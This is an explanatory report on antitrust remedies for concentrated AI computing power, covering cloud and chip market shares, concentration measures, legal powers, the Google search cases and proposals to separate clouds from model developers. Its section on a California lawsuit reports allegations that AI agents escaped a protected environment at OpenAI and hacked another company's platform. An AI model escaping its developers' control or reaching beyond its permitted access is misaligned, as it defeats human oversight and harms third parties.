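# Antitrust remedies for concentrated AI computing power and their effects on AI safety

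## Who owns AI computing power and what the remedies are meant to change

Antitrust remedies for concentrated AI computing power are court orders, settlements and laws that would reduce a few companies' control over the chips and data centres used for advanced AI. The industry calls this computing power "compute", and frontier compute is the portion large enough to train or run the most capable models at a given time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own a great deal of compute and rent much of it out. Nvidia designs most of the chips. All four also build AI models or own shares in companies that do.

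Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, reported that on 8 December 2026 the European Commission placed Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for very large digital platforms. No cloud provider had come under it before. Economists would normally judge such a step by its effect on prices, choice and invention. With AI, a further worry is that a remedy good for competition might speed up a technology that many people want developed more carefully.

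### From chip design to applications

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the industry as a stack of four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. It helps to split hardware into chip design and chip manufacturing, because different companies do each.

Nvidia leads in designing AI chips. Narechania and Sitaraman put its share of the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI at 80 to 95 per cent, but that figure is several years old and leaves out the TPU and Trainium, the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that dominates advanced manufacturing, makes Nvidia's chips. Samsung is the only other company that Narechania and Sitaraman name as able to make chips as small and powerful. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the smallest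 chips.

Cloud companies buy the finished chips, house them in data centres and rent out access to them. The largest, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Smaller "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave concentrate on AI chips. The customers include AI labs, which train frontier models and may be independent, like OpenAI and Anthropic, or part of a larger company, like Google DeepMind. Applications come last in the supply chain. When somebody asked the early ChatGPT a question, the application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

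The table gives each company's main positions. A dash marks a stage where it has no large business.

| Company | Chip design | Chip manufacture | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Market leader | – | Small service of its own; stake in CoreWeave | Investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | – |
| TSMC | – | Market leader | – | Investments approved in OpenAI and Anthropic | – |
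| Amazon | Trainium | – | Largest cloud (AWS) | Own models; 14.7% of Anthropic | Online shop, smart-home devices |
| Microsoft | Own chips, in small numbers | – | Second largest (Azure) | Own models; investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | Office, GitHub |
| Google | TPU | – | Third largest (Google Cloud) | Gemini; 13.7% of Anthropic | Search, Maps, Android |
| OpenAI | Buying part of AMD, an Nvidia rival (late 2025) | – | About 1% of revenue | GPT | ChatGPT |
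| Anthropic | – | – | About 2% of revenue | Claude | Claude |

A company is vertically integrated when it operates at several stages of supply. Google is the most complete example because it designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts Gemini into its own products. Ramzanali (2026), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, contrasts this integration with the dot-com boom, when internet start-ups were separate businesses from the telecommunications companies that carried their traffic.

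Shareholdings link the stages even where no single company operates in all of them. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon holds further loan notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.8 per cent if it converted them all. A group of chip and cloud suppliers also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic stock, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Parekh's *AI: TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC's board approved up to $500 million each for Anthropic and OpenAI.

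These are minority stakes. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) thinks the investors stop short of control only because control would raise red flags, and he sees the stakes as hedges on their own AI work. His account of their motives is a guess, but the conflict of interest is clear without it. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI while owning part of the company.

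### Cloud revenue and chip ownership

Two common measures of the concentration rank the companies differently. The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market analyst. For the third quarter of 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26 per cent of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Press reports in December 2026 still used shares of 28, 21 and 14 per cent, which Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* had published for the last quarter of 2025. The choice of figures hardly affects the three companies' combined share, which is 61 per cent on the newest figures and was 62 per cent a year earlier, so Google's gain came mostly from the other two companies' shares.

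Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different kinds of chips by converting each into "H100-equivalents", the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second divided by the number for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. The method does not account for differences in how well chips perform in practice, so small gaps between companies mean little.

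Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch's totals for individual companies. The last column below divides each total by the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Company | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter 2026 | AI chips owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Approximate share of AI chips |
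|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16% | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 19% | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 26% | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | none | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 4% | just over 1 million | 5% |

The company with the largest cloud owns half as many AI chips as the company with the third largest, partly because cloud share measures revenue from every kind of computing. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3* counts rented servers, the software platforms that run on them and privately hosted clouds, so a bank's payroll database adds to the total just as an AI training run does. Cloud share also leaves out computing that a company keeps for its own use. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI chips but has no cloud share because it has no cloud business. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so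 the revenue is counted under Microsoft and the chips under another company.

Revenue is the natural measure for a competition case about cloud customers. Chip ownership is more useful for judging who could train a dangerous model, or refuse to let another company train one. But ownership does not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceX's (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

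A compute holder is an organisation that can decide how a block of frontier compute is used, whether it owns the compute or rents it long term. Google is a holder because it owns compute, and Anthropic is one through contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A forced sale of a data centre changes its owner but may leave every rental contract in place, while a ban on certain contracts affects who may rent the compute and not who owns it.

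The five best-supplied labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and much else. A new frontier developer could in principle draw on this large remainder, but OpenAI and Anthropic are drawing on it too. Epoch AI calculates that those two would have about 80 per cent of world compute within five years if they started with a fifth between them and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it is still a reason not to design a remedy as though the companies that rent out compute held all the power.

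### Competition law and its remedies

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, aims to stop companies from gaining or keeping power over a market by means other than a better or cheaper product. It forbids rivals from fixing prices, restrains dominant companies from shutting others out, and lets authorities block mergers that would substantially reduce competition. A company does not break the law just by being large. Authorities look at market shares and at concentration indices, which combine those shares into one number, but they must also show harm or a likelihood of it.

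In AI compute, critics worry most about harm from vertical integration. A hyperscaler that rents chips to a lab and also sells a competing model could charge the lab more, make it wait longer for new chips, or favour its own model when selling to customers (known as self-preferencing). Narechania and Sitaraman add concerns that most competition cases don't cover, including the political influence of a few very rich companies and the fragility of a supply chain that depends on one manufacturer. They also doubt that lawsuits are an adequate remedy. Courts take years to decide a case and rule only on the conduct before them, so Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that apply in advance.

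Courts and legislatures can impose two basic kinds of remedy. A structural remedy changes ownership, for example by forcing a company to sell a division, while a conduct remedy changes only how the company must behave. Ramzanali would use both. His preferred measure is a law making Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, in the tradition of American rules that kept railroads from owning coal mines and banks from owning commercial companies. He would also require cloud providers to serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms and let them move their data out quickly and for free.

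The difference lies largely in incentives. A cloud company with no model of its own has no model to favour, so nobody needs to check its contracts for favouritism. But the sale is hard to undo if it proves a mistake, and it would not make the cloud market less concentrated, because Amazon's cloud would still have 26 per cent of the revenue under a new owner. A conduct remedy is easier to adjust, but it leaves the motive to discriminate in place, so it depends on a regulator that can spot evasion and make it expensive. Kirkwood explains that under the Digital Markets Act, Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with duties such as giving customers continuous access to their data in portable form, and the fine for failing can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

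Proposals for AI compute fall into four groups. Structural separation would bar a company that runs a large cloud from owning a business that develops frontier models. Limits on exclusive deals would restrict contracts that tie a lab to one supplier, or that commit a supplier's capacity or distribution to one lab. Cloud switching rules would make it cheaper and technically easier to change providers, partly by cutting egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. Chip enforcement would apply competition law to how Nvidia and other chip suppliers treat customers and rivals.

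Antitrust enforcement against chip suppliers matters largely because chips are scarce. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so suppliers have to choose which customers wait. But Nvidia also depends on its largest customers, since four or five of them account for about half of its data-centre revenue, by its own disclosures.

### The central question

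One argument for reducing these companies' power is that they now decide which labs get capacity and on what terms. A lab with only one supplier can hardly refuse that supplier's demands, but with more to choose from, it could switch. This would help labs equally, whether or not they want to spend time and compute on safety. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that competition might also favour less biased and more private AI products, if consumers prefer them.

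The opposing worry is that remedies could increase racing, in which developers move faster, or do less safety work, than they would if rivals were not competing to be first. If a remedy gives more organisations the means to train frontier models, each may find it harder to slow down. Researchers can test this with formal models of racing, but some evidence of the pressure is already public. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will go further in pacing its development only if the whole industry does the same.

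More developers would also mean more organisations to supervise, and more owners could complicate compute-based oversight, which uses control over chips and data centres to detect, license or limit dangerous AI development. Five companies own 71 per cent of the chips, so a regulator can start with them. Even a concentrated market needs supervision, however, and Ramzanali's package would both break up the hyperscalers and require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities.

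Concentration has not prevented a race either. At the end of 2025, five well-supplied labs were competing at the frontier, and the hyperscalers were funding much of that competition. New owners of compute are also entering the market without help from competition authorities. CoreWeave, SpaceX and Anthropic each took 2 or 3 per cent of cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas that he expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. A remedy should be compared with the market that would develop without it, which may be more or less crowded than today's.

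A remedy could weaken a dominant company without creating a new frontier developer, or it could give an ambitious newcomer cheap compute while the hyperscalers carry on much as before. Assessing each of the four families of remedies means asking which of these outcomes it would bring about, and whether dangerous development would then be easier or harder to restrain.

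## Showing a competition problem and choosing the legal power to fix it

Before ordering a remedy, a competition authority usually has to define a market, measure how concentrated it is, explain how competition suffers, and then find a legal power that allows the remedy. The market definition matters a lot because the same cloud companies can look dominant in one market and ordinary in another.

### Defining the market

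In competition law, a market is a set of products that customers treat as substitutes, within the area where they can buy them. To test a proposed market, authorities imagine that one company sold everything in it and raised prices by about 5 per cent. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow, and authorities add the products those customers would switch to.

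A lab training a frontier model cannot use ordinary web servers, so rented AI chips probably form a market separate from the rest of the cloud. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, call these rented chips "accelerated compute" and argue that they need their own analysis. The market's boundaries are still debatable, because some labs could rent from a neocloud or build their own data centres, and including those options makes the market look less concentrated. Location also matters, because a training run can take place wherever there are chips and electricity, while a British company that wants its data kept nearby has fewer suppliers.

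Market definition can decide a case by itself. In November 2025 a US federal judge rejected an attempt by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge counted TikTok and YouTube among Meta's competitors, and in that wider market the FTC could not show that Meta still had a monopoly. The FTC has appealed, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that business groups have urged the appeals court not to revive the case.

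### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones.

The cloud shares published for the end of 2025 give the three largest companies 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421 points. Many companies share the remaining 37 per cent, and if none of them has more than 4 per cent, together they add at most 145 points. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of cloud spending. If each had 35 per cent, they would contribute 2 × 35² = 2,450 points.

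The US Merger Guidelines, which the Justice Department and the FTC adopted in 2023 and kept in force in February 2025, treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. By that standard the UK cloud market is highly concentrated and the global one is not, although Amazon and Microsoft lead both. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500, which would have made the UK market a borderline case.

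| What the shares measure | Largest shares (%) | Index from those shares | Above 1,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global cloud revenue, end of 2025 | 28, 21, 14 | 1,421 | No |
| Global cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 26, 19, 16 | 1,293 | No |
| UK cloud spending | 35, 35 | 2,450 | Yes |
| AI chips owned worldwide, end of 2025 | 25, 17, 12, 11, 5 | 1,204 | No |
| Sales of graphics processors for AI | Nvidia, at least 80 | At least 6,400 | Yes |

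The last two rows need some care. Chip ownership is not a market, since some owners don't rent out any chips. Nvidia's score is based on an old figure, and the score would be lower if the market included the chips that Google and Amazon design.

None of these rows isolates rented AI chips, but that market is highly concentrated if the three hyperscalers together have more than about 73.5 per cent of it, however they divide that share. Three companies with a combined share of S per cent add least to the index when they are equal in size. They then add S²/3, which passes the 1,800 threshold when S reaches about 73.5. The hyperscalers have 61 per cent of all cloud revenue, and Meyers and Bourreau thought in mid-2025 that these companies were winning a higher proportion of AI developers' business than of ordinary customers'.

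The guidelines use the index to judge mergers, and the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 per cent of the market. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares to the index. If Amazon had 28 per cent of the global market and bought a neocloud with 3 per cent, the deal would add 168 points and give the merged company 31 per cent, so the presumption would apply. With the newer estimate of 26 per cent for Amazon, the deal would add 156 points but leave the merged company with 29 per cent, so the presumption would not apply. The agencies can challenge a deal without the presumption, but having it makes their case much easier. The companies can try to rebut it in court.

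### Whether AI markets are monopolised

Several writers deny that AI has a monopoly problem. In an article published while Lina Khan chaired the FTC, the Cato Institute pointed out that AI start-ups had raised more than $4.7 billion in February 2024 alone. It argued that investors would hardly have put in so much if the winners had already been decided. That evidence is much weaker now because the chip and cloud companies have since become some of the largest investors in the leading labs.

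*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a more detailed case, partly in reply to Narechania and Sitaraman. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. AI models seem to fit this definition because training is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, but the paper argues that only the very best model is so expensive to train. A developer willing to be six months late can match it for a fraction of the cost, and several developers release such models for free.

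Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with social media, where each new user makes the leading service harder to catch. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers. This depends more on building good training environments than on collecting data from users. They add that the hope of some market power encourages companies to innovate, so even if market power did build up, the best remedy might be "nothing, at least for now".

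Their argument about followers is persuasive, although one of their figures understates the cost of following. They cite a report that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a leading model for $294,000, but that sum covered only a late stage of training, on top of a base model that had cost nearly $6 million. They also deliberately leave chips and cloud services out of their analysis, which matters more for compute because a market with many models can still depend on a few suppliers of computing power.

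Meyers and Bourreau, writing for the Brussels think tank CERRE, judge that the market for models looks competitive even on traditional measures, but they call the hyperscalers' strength in accelerated compute "a potential concern". They also think the hyperscalers have so far helped competition among labs on balance, by making it cheaper to start one. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though Meyers and Bourreau say the views are their own.

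Those who favour intervention reply by describing what market power would do. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who describe a "double harm" in which displaced workers earn lower wages while AI costs more. It also quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through pricing, bundling or preferential access to compute. Neither quotation shows that any company has such power today. On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case about models. The case for concern is stronger for compute, but it is incomplete because nobody in this debate has produced reliable market-share figures for rented AI chips.

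### Explaining the harm

To prove the kind of harm Slater describes, an authority would first establish whether the cloud company could hurt a rival lab. If the lab could move its work elsewhere within weeks, a threat to withhold capacity would have little effect.

The authority would then ask whether withholding capacity would be profitable. Normally the cloud company would lose rent, and would gain only if enough of the lab's customers switched to the cloud company's own model. When chips are scarce, however, another customer will take the capacity, so refusing a rival costs very little. Owning shares in a lab also reduces the incentive to refuse it. As a part-owner of Anthropic, Google would bear some of any loss it inflicted on Anthropic, but none of the loss to a lab in which it had no stake.

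Finally, the authority would need evidence that customers are worse off, through higher prices or a poorer choice of models. Meyers and Bourreau found only limited evidence in 2025 that hyperscalers had unduly constrained AI developers' choices. To act on compute, the authority would need better evidence, such as internal documents or records of who waited longest for new chips.

### What each legal power can order

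All the main powers allow a forced sale in some circumstances, but they demand very different proof.

| Legal power | What the authority must show | When it can lead to a forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| US monopolisation law (Sherman Act, section 2) | A company gained or kept a monopoly by excluding rivals | When there is stronger proof that the unlawful conduct created or preserved the monopoly |
| US merger law (Clayton Act, section 7) | A purchase of shares or assets may substantially lessen competition | Often, but only for what the company bought |
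| A new US statute | Whatever Congress decides, which need not include any wrongdoing | When Congress requires it |
| EU abuse-of-dominance law (Article 102) | A dominant company abused its position | When no conduct remedy would work as well, or when an equally effective one would burden the company more |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A designated company broke one of the Act's duties | After at least three findings of breach in eight years and a further investigation |
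| UK market investigation | Some feature of a market harms competition, even if nobody broke the law | When a sale is a proportionate way to end the harm |
| UK digital-markets regime | A company with entrenched power in a digital activity has "strategic market status", and something about that activity harms competition | When a sale is a proportionate way to end the harm |

The laws against monopoly and abuse of dominance are a poor fit for the general cloud market. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. EU courts presume dominance at 50 per cent, and the European Commission seldom finds it below 40. Amazon has 26 per cent of the cloud market worldwide. Enforcers would need to define a narrower market or, in Europe, could argue that several companies were dominant together, which is hard to prove. The EU's Digital Markets Act does not require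 a finding of dominance, and it now covers Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. But it mainly regulates conduct, and a forced sale could only follow years of repeated breaches.

US merger law is more useful against big cloud companies' stakes in AI labs than against their cloud businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google largely built those businesses themselves, so a court would have few acquisitions to undo. The law also covers purchases of part of a company, such as their stakes in AI labs. In the leading precedent, the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the chemicals company du Pont had broken the law by acquiring 23 per cent of General Motors about forty years earlier, and in 1961 it required du Pont to sell the shares. Amazon would hold almost the same proportion of Anthropic if it converted all its loan notes, but the government would still have to show probable harm to competition for the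 stake to be unlawful.

Acquisitions of young AI companies can fall outside EU merger review because, as Bologa explains, the Commission normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million. Nvidia agreed to pay almost $13 billion for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that earns only about $150 million a year.

UK market investigations require the least proof of wrongdoing, and they have led to break-ups. The CMA's predecessor made the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted without finding that BAA had broken the law. But splitting a global cloud business is much harder than selling a British airport. A UK order would be most legally secure if it covered only business in the UK, but most frontier compute is elsewhere.

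Congress has the most freedom to act. It could separate cloud businesses from AI model businesses across the whole industry without proving that any company had done anything wrong, which helps explain why Ramzanali asks for legislation rather than a lawsuit. But Congress would first have to pass the law, and companies could then challenge it on constitutional grounds.

### The Google search case

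The government's case against Google over internet search is the best recent test of whether American judges will break up a technology company. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully protected a monopoly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The government and a group of states then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser at once, and its Android operating system if competition had not improved after five years. They also asked him to ban nearly all payments for search placement and make Google share data with rivals, for up to ten years. Google offered instead to give up exclusive contracts for three years.

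Mehta's September 2025 decision, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), fell between the two. He refused to order either sale and let the payments continue, but he banned exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search data and sell them search results while they build their own systems. The order lasts six years. He rejected a duty to report new investments. He also rejected a ban on self-preferencing because he found no legal or factual basis for it in the case.

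His reasons for refusing the Chrome sale would matter in almost any attempt to split a cloud company:

- **Cause.** A forced sale requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly. The government did not have to prove that Google would have lost its position without the contracts. But Google had also succeeded through better search results and heavy investment, and Mehta could not attribute enough of its dominance to the contracts.
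- **Milder remedies.** The government had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale. This weighs more heavily when, as here, the company did not create its monopoly by buying competitors.
- **Fit.** The unlawful contracts concerned other companies' devices and browsers, not Google's ownership of Chrome. More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users were outside the United States, although the case concerned only the American market.
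- **Practicality.** Chrome relies on Google's engineers, data centres and security systems, and Mehta doubted that it would work as well under a new owner.

Separating Amazon's cloud business might be more practical than separating Chrome from Google, since the cloud business already sells to outside customers and Amazon reports its profits separately. But a court would also need proof that unlawful conduct explained Amazon's position in the cloud market, which would be much harder to show because Amazon entered early and spent heavily.

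Generative AI also made Mehta more cautious. No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedies hearing chatbots were central to the case. He wrote that judges had no particular talent for predicting the future. A court asked to restructure AI compute would have to predict the future of a market that changes even faster.

Commentators disagreed about the ruling. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thought that Mehta was right not to order a break-up, while ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, predicted that the decision would make other break-ups unlikely. In its separate case over Google's advertising technology, the Justice Department argued that Mehta had refused a sale because of facts that did not apply there. This did not persuade Judge Leonie Brinkema, who also declined to break up Google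 in September 2026. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found serious violations and then left Google with the means to commit them. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which had filed briefs supporting the government.

The federal agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, including the Meta case, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

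Both sides have appealed in the search case. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want to keep that finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the enforcers win on these payments, that would strengthen the case for limits on exclusive deals but would do less for anyone seeking a forced sale.

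### The California suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a suit in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. No ordinary competition remedy would provide such a ban. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice and, despite its name, is not mainly an antitrust law. They therefore do not have to define a market or show that anyone has a monopoly, but they do have to show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge.

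Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It also quotes the defendants' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building superintelligence and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment of life. No court had ruled on the suit by 13 November.

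State governments are seeking narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

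Even a complete victory for the nonprofits would not change who owns compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are not defendants, so capacity that OpenAI or Anthropic could no longer use for training might go to another developer, including Microsoft's own AI teams. The defendants would also risk breaking competition law if they tried to settle the matter by agreeing with each other to slow down, because the law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of making such an agreement. A court order that bound each company individually would not carry the same risk.

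## Separating cloud ownership from model development

Structural separation would put cloud providers and AI labs under different owners. Supporters often cite the Hepburn Act of 1906. American railroads that owned coal mines had a reason to delay their competitors' coal, and the act stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake.

Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, cites an FTC inquiry that found a hyperscaler had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could supply its partner, a large AI developer. This single case shows that a cloud company's partnership with a developer can affect who gets chips, but not how common the practice is.

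### What the proposals would forbid

The most detailed proposal is Ramzanali's sample bill, which he wrote for Congress to adapt. Starting twelve months after enactment, it would bar a cloud provider from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software delivered over the internet. The ban would also cover any company that owns a cloud provider, so Amazon could not comply by keeping its models and its cloud in different subsidiaries. A cloud provider could still offer both rented servers and the platforms on which customers build software, because Ramzanali thinks that separating them is not feasible today.

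The bill covers businesses that merely use AI as well as AI labs, so Amazon would have to separate its cloud business from its online shop, and Microsoft would have to separate Azure from Office. The bill also sets no minimum size, so a lab that rented spare servers to outsiders would become a cloud provider and would have to give up one business or the other. That could affect SpaceX, which trains frontier models and has 2 or 3 per cent of the cloud market.

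The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the bill. Anyone injured by a violation could also sue for three times their losses, so a lab would not have to wait for the government to act. The bill mainly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a supplier competes with its customers, but Ramzanali also wants to stop companies from using profits in one market to take over another.

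One of the bill's provisions would weaken oversight of AI. It tells the Commerce Department to complete a rule, proposed in 2024, that would make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. But the department would have to delete the requirement that providers tell the government when one of those customers trains a very large AI model.

Narechania and Sitaraman make a simpler proposal in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. A cloud company would own no models or applications and would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity. They do not draft a statute, so whoever wrote one would have to choose the enforcer. Their main concern is self-preferencing, and they favour separation largely because it is easy to police.

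AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives federal policymakers a list of possible separations. It does not match each to a particular harm, but the likely harms are fairly clear. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

| Possible separation | Example of the effect | Likely harm addressed |
|---|---|---|
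| Cloud companies may not sell foundation models | Google gives up Gemini or its cloud | A cloud company favours its own model |
| Big technology companies must sell their clouds | Amazon loses AWS but may keep its models | One company has power over many markets |
| Foundation-model companies may not enter related AI markets | Anthropic gives up its coding tool, Claude Code | A lab cuts off or copies its customers |
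| Chip designers may not invest in AI developers | Nvidia sells its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | A chip supplier favours labs it partly owns |
| Big technology companies may not own data centres | Google and Meta rent all their compute | A few companies hoard compute |

The remedies in the first two rows can produce very different companies, although they sound alike. Under the first, Amazon could keep its cloud and shut down its model business. Under the second, it could keep the model business but would have to buy compute from its former cloud subsidiary.

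AI Now has also argued that separation would make AI safer. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) asked the FTC to explore structural measures against the largest cloud companies and their AI models. They expected these measures to reduce "the drive to push AI products first to market" and to make it clearer which company was responsible for testing a product. Separation could plausibly clarify responsibility, because separate companies need contracts that set out who does what. The argument that it would reduce haste looks weaker now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have kept pace with Google despite owning little compute. Taking labs away from cloud companies would therefore still leave plenty of rivals competing to release products first.

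### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted any such separation. In late 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed a framework for one. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would separate AI infrastructure from AI systems and require federal charters and safety testing. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 similarly separated ordinary banks from securities firms. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that unions and public-interest representatives would get seats on company boards. As of 4 December, the proposal was still a framework. Ramzanali's bill has no comparable safety-testing requirement.

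Two older bills, neither of which became law, would have allowed the FTC to judge large platforms individually and separate them from businesses that created conflicts of interest. They were the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, on which Ramzanali modelled his own clause, and the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced a milder bill in June 2026 to stop large platforms from discriminating against outside services, according to the Miami Herald, which reported that technology groups opposed it even before the official announcement. The bill would not require any company to sell assets.

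### Choices in designing a separation

A company can sell a business or spin it off, which means making it a separate company and giving the shares to existing shareholders. Few buyers could afford Amazon's cloud, and most of those would raise competition problems of their own, so a spin-off is more realistic. At first the same shareholders would own both companies, which is one reason for Ramzanali's rule that nobody may work for both or sit on both boards.

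A separately run subsidiary is a weaker alternative because the parent still collects the profits. Much of that arrangement already exists. Ramzanali points out that the heads of AWS and Google Cloud are called chief executives and that the parent companies report cloud revenue separately, but the conflict of interest remains.

His own bill bans combining lines of business and lets the company choose which one to leave. That choice greatly affects who ends up with the compute.

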